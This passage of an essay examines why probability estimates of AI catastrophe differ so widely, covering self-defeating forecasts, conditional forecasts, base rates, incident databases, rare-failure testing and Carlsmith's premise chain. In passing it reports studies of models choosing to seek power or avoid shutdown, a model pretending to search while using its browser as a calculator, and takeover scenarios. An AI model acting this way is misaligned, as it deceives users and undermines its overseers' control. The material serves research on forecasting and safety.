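In the example with a single correct answer, publishing that answer, 20%, leaves the risk at 20%. Publishing 30% lowers it to 15%, and publishing 60% removes it. A forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy therefore has a motive to exaggerate. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists have this motive, and that it explains why they often sound more alarmed in the popular press than in their papers, but the post offers no data. Exaggeration also works only while people believe it. Once readers learn to halve a forecaster's numbers, they respond less to each one, and the response function she relied on no longer holds.

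Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't fix this. Forecasting competitions generally use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Honest reporting is guaranteed to give the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't influence the event. In the example above, the correct forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 27.5% has a better expected score, about 0.149, even though the true risk would then be only about 16%. The higher forecast makes a catastrophe less likely and the outcome therefore easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the forecast's error worsens it.

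Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate once its own effect on the outcome is counted. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions only, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they liked to an accurate one, provided the forecaster's influence on the outcome has a known limit.

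The incentive can also favour understatement. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models events whose probability moves toward the forecast an expert publishes. If an event would otherwise have a 20% chance, and publication moves that chance a quarter of the way toward the forecast, the expert gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 5%. Chan proposes paying experts a fixed fee and penalising them when an audit finds that they misreported. Auditing p(doom) estimates this way would require some independent idea of the right answer.

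### When no published number is right

Now suppose a government imposes strict controls on AI if the official forecast is 10% or more, and otherwise does nothing. The risk is 30% without the controls and 2% with them.

No forecast can be correct here. If the forecaster publishes a figure of 10% or more, the government imposes the controls and the risk is 2%. If she publishes anything lower, the government does nothing and the risk is 30%. A forecast of 30% therefore produces a risk of 2%, and a forecast of 2% produces a risk of 30%. The pencil argument fails because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 10%.

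A reader of the Substack post doubted that such cases matter much in practice. He thought a forecaster could usually find a stable answer for quantities that vary smoothly, and that failures need something odd, such as a friend who deliberately runs a half marathon in a different time from the one you predicted. For AI he may be right, since many governments and companies would be reacting, each with its own threshold. Uncertainty about a single threshold also smooths the curve. If the government's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5% and 15%, there is a correct forecast of about 11.6%. At that figure the government has a 65.8% chance of acting, and

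0.658 × 2% + 0.342 × 30% = 11.6%.

But once the government has decided, the risk is either 2% or 30%. Although 11.6% is correct as an average, it doesn't show the fact that matters most to the government, which is that its decision changes the risk by a factor of 15.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

The forecaster could publish both numbers, 30% without controls and 2% with them. Her announcement may determine which applies, but it doesn't make either false.

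*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) examines when a conditional forecast can be correct even though it affects the outcome. In one example, policymakers order social distancing if they expect many cases in an epidemic, and the distancing then prevents the cases. No single forecast of the case numbers can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the policymakers do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's warming projections are also conditional, giving a temperature for each of several emissions scenarios. The method depends on the forecast affecting the outcome only through the stated condition, such as distancing. Boeken and his coauthors prove that if this requirement is not met, a forecaster who knows only which things influence which, and not how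 strongly, cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

This requirement is hard to meet for AI. Suppose a forecaster announces a 30% risk if governments sign no treaty. They sign none, but the announcement frightens companies into spending far more on safety, so the risk is no longer 30%. To rule this out, the condition would have to cover everything that readers might do in response to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues concede that the assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

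Another difficulty is that only one of the conditions is ever met. If the government imposes controls, nobody will learn whether the 30% was accurate, and a forecaster can exploit that. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a manager has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%, and picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 25%, the manager picks the better option. Its result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better option, the manager picks the worse one, which halves the chance of success but lowers the forecaster's expected penalty to 0.19. Nobody can check the false 20%, because the manager never tries that option.

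Their main negative result is more general. Unless someone restricts how people may respond to the forecast, no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest can be relied on to reward correct conditional forecasts, even when the condition captures all of the forecast's influence. They offer two partial remedies:

- Pay the forecaster mostly according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This works if the decision-maker always takes the option that the forecast makes look best, and if the options differ by some known minimum amount. It still gives no strict incentive for honesty about the options that nobody takes.
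- Compare the stated probabilities with how often the event happened under each condition. For yes-or-no events this needs at least two observations of every condition that occurs.

Neither is much use for an existential catastrophe, because nobody could collect payment after one or observe the same century twice. They might help with smaller, repeated events, such as security failures at AI companies with and without a particular safeguard.

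Even an accurate pair of conditional forecasts can mislead a government about what its policy would achieve. Suppose that AI is easy to control in half of all possible futures, where the risk is 2%, and hard to control in the other half, where it is 30%. A treaty makes no difference in either. But where AI is easy to control it also develops slowly, which gives diplomats time, so governments sign a treaty in 90% of the easy futures and in only 10% of the hard ones. The risk given a treaty is then

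0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%,

and the risk given no treaty is 27.2%. Both figures are correct, yet the treaty is useless. If governments instead signed treaties mainly when AI frightened them, in 10% of the easy futures and 90% of the hard ones, the same useless treaty would go with the higher risk. A government deciding whether to sign needs to know what would happen if it brought the treaty about, and the probability of doom in futures that happen to contain a treaty doesn't tell it that. The main results of Boeken and his coauthors assume that no such hidden common cause exists.

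Conditional forecasts also leave out how likely each condition is. A government choosing between policies doesn't need those probabilities, but anyone who wants a single p(doom) has to estimate the chance of each response and take a weighted average of the conditional forecasts. Estimating those chances brings back the problem of self-defeating forecasts.

### How much disagreement about AI comes from expected responses?

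Two people might agree that the risk from AI is 30% without a serious response and 2% with one. If one is 97% sure that the response will come, her p(doom) is 2.8%. If the other gives it a 5% chance, his is 28.6%. Learning more about AI systems might not close this tenfold gap, which comes from their different expectations about politics, so they would do better to discuss those.

Some researchers give very different risk estimates for different responses. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out five levels of effort. At the highest level, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. At the middle level, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months over its rivals. At the lowest, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%. His estimate varies more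 than tenfold with the response, but the plan may not account for all of that difference, because a world capable of such cooperation may be safer for other reasons.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has also separated its forecasts from its recommendations. *AI 2027* was a forecast, and it ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 the group followed it with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The proposal, *AI 2040*, describes how the United States and China might bring about the delay, and calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". It gives something like the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan, and thinks that under current conditions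 humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Someone who shared his view of the technology but felt sure the two governments would make a deal would therefore have a p(doom) of about 15%, and would seem more optimistic than he is.

These figures show that different expectations about the response could produce widely different estimates, but not that they explain why existing estimates differ. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes that they explain at least some of the difference, again without data. One forecasting panel has given separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress, though these scenarios concern how fast the technology advances and only indirectly how people respond to it.

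Different expectations about how people will respond can also explain only a limited gap between estimates. Two people who both accept Greenblatt's 7% with full cooperation and 75% with almost no effort can't differ by more than a factor of 11, and they differ by that much only if one is certain of full cooperation and the other of almost no effort. If one gives full cooperation a 90% chance and almost no effort 10%, and the other reverses those chances, their estimates are about 14% and 68%, a factor of five. A gap between 1% and 50% would also require some disagreement about the technology. To reach 99.99%, Yampolskiy must think either that nothing people might do would help or that they are virtually certain not to do it.

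Researchers could measure the effect by asking each person to estimate how likely each of several specified responses is and how high the risk would be under each one. They could then recalculate everyone's p(doom) using the same probabilities for the responses. If the recalculated estimates were close together, the original disagreement was mostly about what governments and companies will do. If they stayed far apart, it was mostly about how dangerous the technology is and how well any response would work.

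## Why is there no reliable base rate for an AI catastrophe?

A base rate like the ones car insurers use could settle much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such rate exists. They reissued the essay in October 2026 and wrote that estimates had become no more rigorous since 2024.

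Narayanan and Kapoor start from the reference class problem, which the car insurer faced with the teenage driver from a village. They argue that its severity depends on how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. For a coin toss, the two are practically identical. For car accidents, switching from one sensible dataset to another might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The resemblance is weaker for political crises. Extinction by AI has no reference class at all, because it depends on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people could lose control of it, and no past event provides evidence about either.

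Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, thinks people give up on reference classes too easily. His example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so before, but a Greek exit would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which had happened before. Suppose these classes gave rates of 30%, 10% and 5%. A forecaster couldn't tell which was right, but she would have grounds to doubt anyone who said 0.01% or 95%, and she could adjust for whatever was special about Greece. Tetlock defends this method even for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

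The method works for Greece because the new case would have the same cause as the old ones, governments bargaining under pressure. For AI, it would help if some of the available reference classes shared a cause with the feared event, or if they all yielded similar base rates.

### Species, revolutions, accidents and false prophets

Species die out often enough for us to estimate a rate. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a study of recent extinctions, uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which for humans would mean a risk of 0.02% per century. But about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, which is nearly 2% of the number of species in the study and roughly 75 times what the background rate predicts. So even within this reference class, the base rate depends heavily on the period.

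Humans are also an unusual species because we live in almost every environment on Earth and can recognise and respond to threats, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, though we invent new threats too. Past extinctions of species are most useful for showing that a more capable species can wipe out a less capable one without intending to. Our own ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction, according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). That makes the fear of AI less fanciful, but it doesn't give us a rate for AI catastrophe, because Neanderthals didn't design their competitors and couldn't test them first.

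People often compare the economic effects of AI to those of the Industrial Revolution, which provides some evidence about how long a technology takes to spread and whose work it replaces. But there have been only a couple of transformations on that scale, and none required people to control machines that could make plans.

Industrial accidents are far more common, and they show how organisations come to ignore alarms or switch off safeguards, as AI companies did before some of the agent incidents of 2026. But they are a poor guide to the size of an AI disaster. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, while a global catastrophe would kill about 800 million. An AI system could also adapt to the people trying to stop it, which a gas leak can't do.

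Sceptics often prefer a fourth class, failed predictions of doom. algon33's *the doomers were right* summarises the argument before questioning it: people said that television would destroy reading and that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and Socrates thought books would ruin people's memories, yet the world has thrived. Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to the old fears about coffee. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, but argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and their ideas have spread in such similar ways, that the predictions probably share some cause, whether or not a given danger is real.

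If that is right, the fact that many people are alarmed about AI is weak evidence of danger, because they would probably be alarmed whether or not it was dangerous. That is a reason not to raise one's estimate because of the alarm, but it is not a reason to lower the estimate below what it would have been if nobody had said anything. Scott Alexander made a related objection on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, arguing that an example of a failed prediction shows only that such predictions can fail.

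A list of failed warnings can't provide a failure rate either, because it leaves out the warnings that came true, such as those about pandemics and hijacked airliners. Even a complete list of extinction warnings would contain only failed ones, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

### What zero events can tell us

An event that has never happened can still have an estimated probability. The standard method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

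(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

When *s* is zero, this becomes 1/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that before seeing any data, we considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In effect it adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

AI has not caused an existential catastrophe in any year, so *s* is zero. But *n* depends on when we start counting. People have used chatbots widely for about four years, researchers have worked on AI for about seventy, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000.

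| Years counted | *n* | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used chatbots | 4 | 17% | 67% |
| AI research | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Humanity | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |

The last column applies the same assumptions to a ten-year period, which gives a chance of 10/(*n* + 11). Every row uses the same arithmetic and the same number of catastrophes, so the choice of class alone makes the highest estimate for next year about 33,000 times the lowest. Counting from the start of AI research gives a figure close to Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support his view.

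The trials don't have to be years, either. If we count economic transformations and accept that there have been two, the chance that the next one ends in extinction is 1/4. If we count technologies that people expected to end civilisation, and suppose there were fifty false alarms, the chance for the fifty-first is 1/52, or about 2%, which may be higher than a sceptic who relies on that record would expect.

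With a short record, the result depends mostly on the imaginary trials. After four years without a catastrophe, the rule counts one imaginary catastrophe in six years, which gives 17%. Statisticians also use a variant, named after Harold Jeffreys, that adds only half an imaginary event and half a non-event, which gives 0.5/5, or 10%. Both versions use only the number of years and events, so either would assign the same chance of causing human extinction to a brand of toaster that had been on sale for four years.

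We reject the toaster figure because we know how toasters work. A forecaster who understood advanced AI that well could start from a better assumption than Laplace's and make a better estimate. But her estimate would come from her understanding of AI, and the number of years without a catastrophe would hardly affect it.

### Can survivors trust a clean record?

Also, only survivors can read a record of past extinctions. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate natural risks. They give the example of an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and would leave humanity a 10% chance of surviving.

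Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The eruption happens on 500 of them. People survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. Historians who took that 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the worse the error. If eruptions always killed everyone, no historian would find one in their planet's past, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events certain to wipe us out. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) also argued that our survival so far can't by itself show that such events are rare.

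In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) disagrees. He accepts that survivors see too few disasters, but he thinks the argument overlooks that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 inhabited planets. In each period, every planet in one group has a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone on it, and every planet in the other has a 1% chance. After ten periods, about one planet in the dangerous group still has people on it, compared with about 904 in the safe group. Someone on an inhabited planet who doesn't know which group it is in should be nearly certain that it is in the safe one. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency in a long record is a fair guide to the true one. The two sides differ over whether observers may treat their own existence as evidence.

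Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the problem matters. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in a million, so they are almost certain that the true risk is lower. They then allowed for the bias that arises because only a species with scientists can do this calculation. If science could have emerged at any time, this upper limit on the annual risk rises only to about 1 in 12,000. The bias becomes severe only if science could not have emerged until nearly 200,000 years had passed. They consider that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

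This dispute matters less for AI than it seems to, because four years without a catastrophe are weak evidence whichever side is right. Even if chatbots had carried a 20% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 41% chance of surviving those four years.

A more serious problem is that the years without a catastrophe involved different AI systems. The limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and they say no similar limit exists for new ones. They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the extinction risk that year was still more than four times their limit for natural causes.

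People who worry about AI mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet. The chatbots of 2022 couldn't have taken over the world, so the fact that they didn't is no evidence about systems that could. The record is evidence against predictions that models as capable as today's would already have caused a catastrophe, and it will become more informative if models keep improving and nothing terrible happens. But a forecaster still has to judge how much one generation of models reveals about the next, and she can't work that out from the number of years without a catastrophe.

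### From small harms to large ones

When the record contains no large disasters, it may be possible to estimate their frequency from small ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. According to figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about once every 6 million. No human has ever seen an impact of either size, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. Asteroids of every size obey the same physics, and studying them does not change their behavior.

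Researchers have tried something similar with terrorism. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study that recorded the number of deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The data followed a power law, meaning that the probability of an attack with at least *x* deaths is roughly

P(*x*) = C*x*^(−*a*),

where C and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If *a* is 1, attacks that kill ten times as many people are ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, they are a hundred times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it to eight billion deaths. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, did that and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause human extinction in the next 50 years, then advised readers not to take the number very seriously.

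The data covered about three orders of magnitude, from attacks that killed a few people to attacks that killed thousands, and the estimate required extending the trend over another seven. A downward curve too slight to notice in the data would make the estimate at least 1,000 times lower. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years. With an exponent of 3, each tenfold increase in deaths is about 32 times rarer than with an exponent of 1.5, which compounds to a factor of about 30 billion over seven such increases. Future weapons might change the slope again. This is close to the best case for such an estimate, because there are thousands of incidents and a clear pattern.

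titotal thinks the same exercise for AI would be worse. There have been far fewer deaths from AI than from terrorism, so the line would be hard to fit. If somebody did manage to fit one, it would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI. A sceptic who welcomed that result would be making the bicycle mistake.

Researchers have a growing record of AI incidents, but little of it measures harm in a way that would let them fit such a line. The largest collection, *RiskNet* (2026), groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents. The number of reports per incident follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.5, but this describes publicity rather than harm, since a harmless but funny failure can attract more coverage than a fatal one.

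Other collections do rate severity, with limited results. The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores incidents on ten kinds of harm, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the scores as rankings. A score of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the scores can't be used to extrapolate to more severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of self-driving vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025 were rated negligible or minor and only three were rated substantial, which is too few to show the shape of the severity distribution's tail. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reviewed existing databases in early 2025 and found that they had no field for severity.

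Counts of AI incidents are also inconsistent and incomplete. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm for an incident and lists potential harms separately as hazards. Both rely on information that people publish or volunteer, a limit that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also notes, so their totals are at best a rough lower bound. If the number of reports doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested.

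Better records could solve some of this problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. If reports also gave deaths or financial losses, and companies disclosed how much people used each system, researchers could work out whether harm per use was rising. They could perhaps also estimate the chance of an accident several times worse than any so far, which would be valuable to insurers. But estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from these records would require extrapolating even further than the attempt that failed for terrorism.

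### Predicting rare failures from tests

AI researchers can run a model millions of times and measure how often it fails, an advantage that people who study terrorism don't have. Rare failures matter at that scale, because if each query has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures. The team, mostly from Anthropic, wrote many prompts asking for something harmful, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. For each prompt they measured the probability that the model would comply, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. They then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. The method uses extreme value theory, the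 branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of measurements.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also predicted how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. Unlike the extrapolation for terrorism, these forecasts could be checked by running the larger test. But the larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and both contained the same kinds of prompt. The researchers did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

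*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast a new model's misbehaviour from real conversations. The researchers took users' conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. They measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared those rates with the rates after release. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

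In their largest miss, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, which is where forecasts matter most.

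Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is a little under 10%. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as use a new tool, tests based on old conversations may never reveal failures involving that ability.

Newer methods need fewer samples to measure rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An answer that rare usually wouldn't appear at all in 500 samples from the original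 model.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages. For example, they find the prompts that produce the worst tenth of responses, then search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Four such stages reach a probability of 1 in 10,000. They applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure how often a model writes far too much. Their results depend on the artificial set of prompts they start from, and they warn against reading the numbers as rates in real use.

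All of these methods estimate the rate at which an existing model does a specified bad thing in response to a known mix of prompts. This is something like a true base rate, and anyone with access to the model can check it. A company could use it to decide whether to release a model, and it makes some failures foreseeable. To turn it into a p(doom), you would also need to know how a future model will differ, how often a bad action gets past the people and software watching for it, and how often the damage then becomes permanent. Tests on today's models don't provide this information.

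## Can the risk be calculated from its parts?

When nobody can count past catastrophes, a forecaster can still split a future one into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. The best-known attempt comes from a philosopher who was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070 because their goals differ from the ones people intended. He broke it into six premises and gave each a probability:

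1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, business strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. (65%)
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use. (40%)
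4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probability of the whole chain is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%.

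In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, but raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would be enough to bring the total above 10%. Someone who now considers the first premise certain and keeps his other five figures gets 7.9%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on their product. Lowering every figure by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6%, about a third of the original. Raising every figure by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to 13%, more than double the original. Yet hardly anyone could say with confidence whether premise 3, for example, deserves 40% or 50%.

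Carlsmith reported that his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for the premises, and that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had doubts because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and because most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He published numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder for readers to disagree with him productively.

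### Other people's figures for the same premises

Open Philanthropy collected a dozen reviews of the report, and the reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 and the figures of three reviewers: AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, philosopher David Thorstad, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

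| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
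| 6. Loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The last two rows don't always match. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a group's medians needn't multiply to its median total. Garfinkel accepted his product but said in the comments on *Reviews of is power seeking AI an existential risk* that its size had surprised him, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

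### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Critics say this method is prone to what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that anyone could invent dozens more conditions, such as that the vacuum of space hasn't collapsed. If a forecaster is too modest to give any of these more than 99%, ten of them lower her estimate by about a tenth, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

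Carlsmith accepted that his method might have some downward bias. He tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also argued, in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, that people who don't split a claim up can overlook how many things have to happen for it to come true, which would make a direct estimate too high. So at least one of Kokotajlo's two figures, 44% and 65%, is off, but the gap between them doesn't show which.

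Another reviewer, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, objected that Carlsmith had split up the wrong outcome. Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival needs six things, each 80% likely given the ones before. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the risk is 74%. The same reluctance to give probabilities near 100% now makes the risk look higher. Both ways of dividing the problem are mathematically valid, and a forecaster with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from each. Real forecasters don't, so their estimates depend on which way they divide it.

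The product also leaves out other routes to disaster. A company might deploy a dangerous system even though it doesn't look attractive, or researchers might build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for cases like these. He also excluded catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, so his figure is lower than a p(doom) that covers every kind of AI catastrophe. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% when he included other AI catastrophes.

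Then there is the question of how the premises depend on one another. The formula allows for dependence, because each probability assumes the earlier premises, but people may not adjust their figures enough. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, three premises are each 80% likely; if it is easy, each is 10% likely. Considered separately, each premise has a probability of 45%, and multiplying them gives 9%. The correct answer is

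0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 26%.

If the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, so a careful forecaster would raise the probability of the second premise from 45% to 72% and that of the third to 79%. Someone who raises them less will underestimate the risk. Dependence can also lower a probability. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make premise 5 less likely given premise 4.

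### When each premise is a range

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, although he was unsure of all of them. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates argued that using single probabilities hides how low the risk most likely is.

Suppose a catastrophe requires four premises to be true, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. Each probability averages 50%, so the mean risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the most common result is two low figures and two high ones, which gives a risk of 0.81%, and this is also the median. In one of the 16 possible combinations, all four figures are high and the risk is 66%, and this case accounts for about two-thirds of the mean. High figures can't make up for a low one, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

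Bates surveyed 42 people from LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and the Effective Altruism Forum about a version of Carlsmith's premises that had no deadline and assumed someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, and when he asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. He then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each premise, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or more. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which a few high values hardly affect. The simple mean of the same results was about 9.6%.

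Several readers of the essay objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, someone betting on the outcome should treat it as 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone offering bets at those odds would expect to lose money. By this reasoning, 9.6% is a better summary of the simulation than 1.6% if the aim is a p(doom). Bates replied that he cared more about the shape of the distribution than about any average. He thinks that if the world is probably either quite safe or very dangerous, people should spend more on finding out which, instead of preparing for a medium risk that may not exist.

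Mixing different people's answers can also lower the mean estimate. If an optimist gives 10% to each of the six premises and a pessimist gives 99% to each, their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks the answer for each premise at random from one or the other, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the resulting combinations are ones that neither person believes. The effect in the survey was smaller but still large. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a simple mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% for the mixtures. Removing the most extreme answers, the highest and lowest tenth for each question, raises the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

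The skew affects any long chain of uncertain premises. But the ranges in this simulation came from disagreement among 42 readers of a few websites, who may all be wrong in the same direction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

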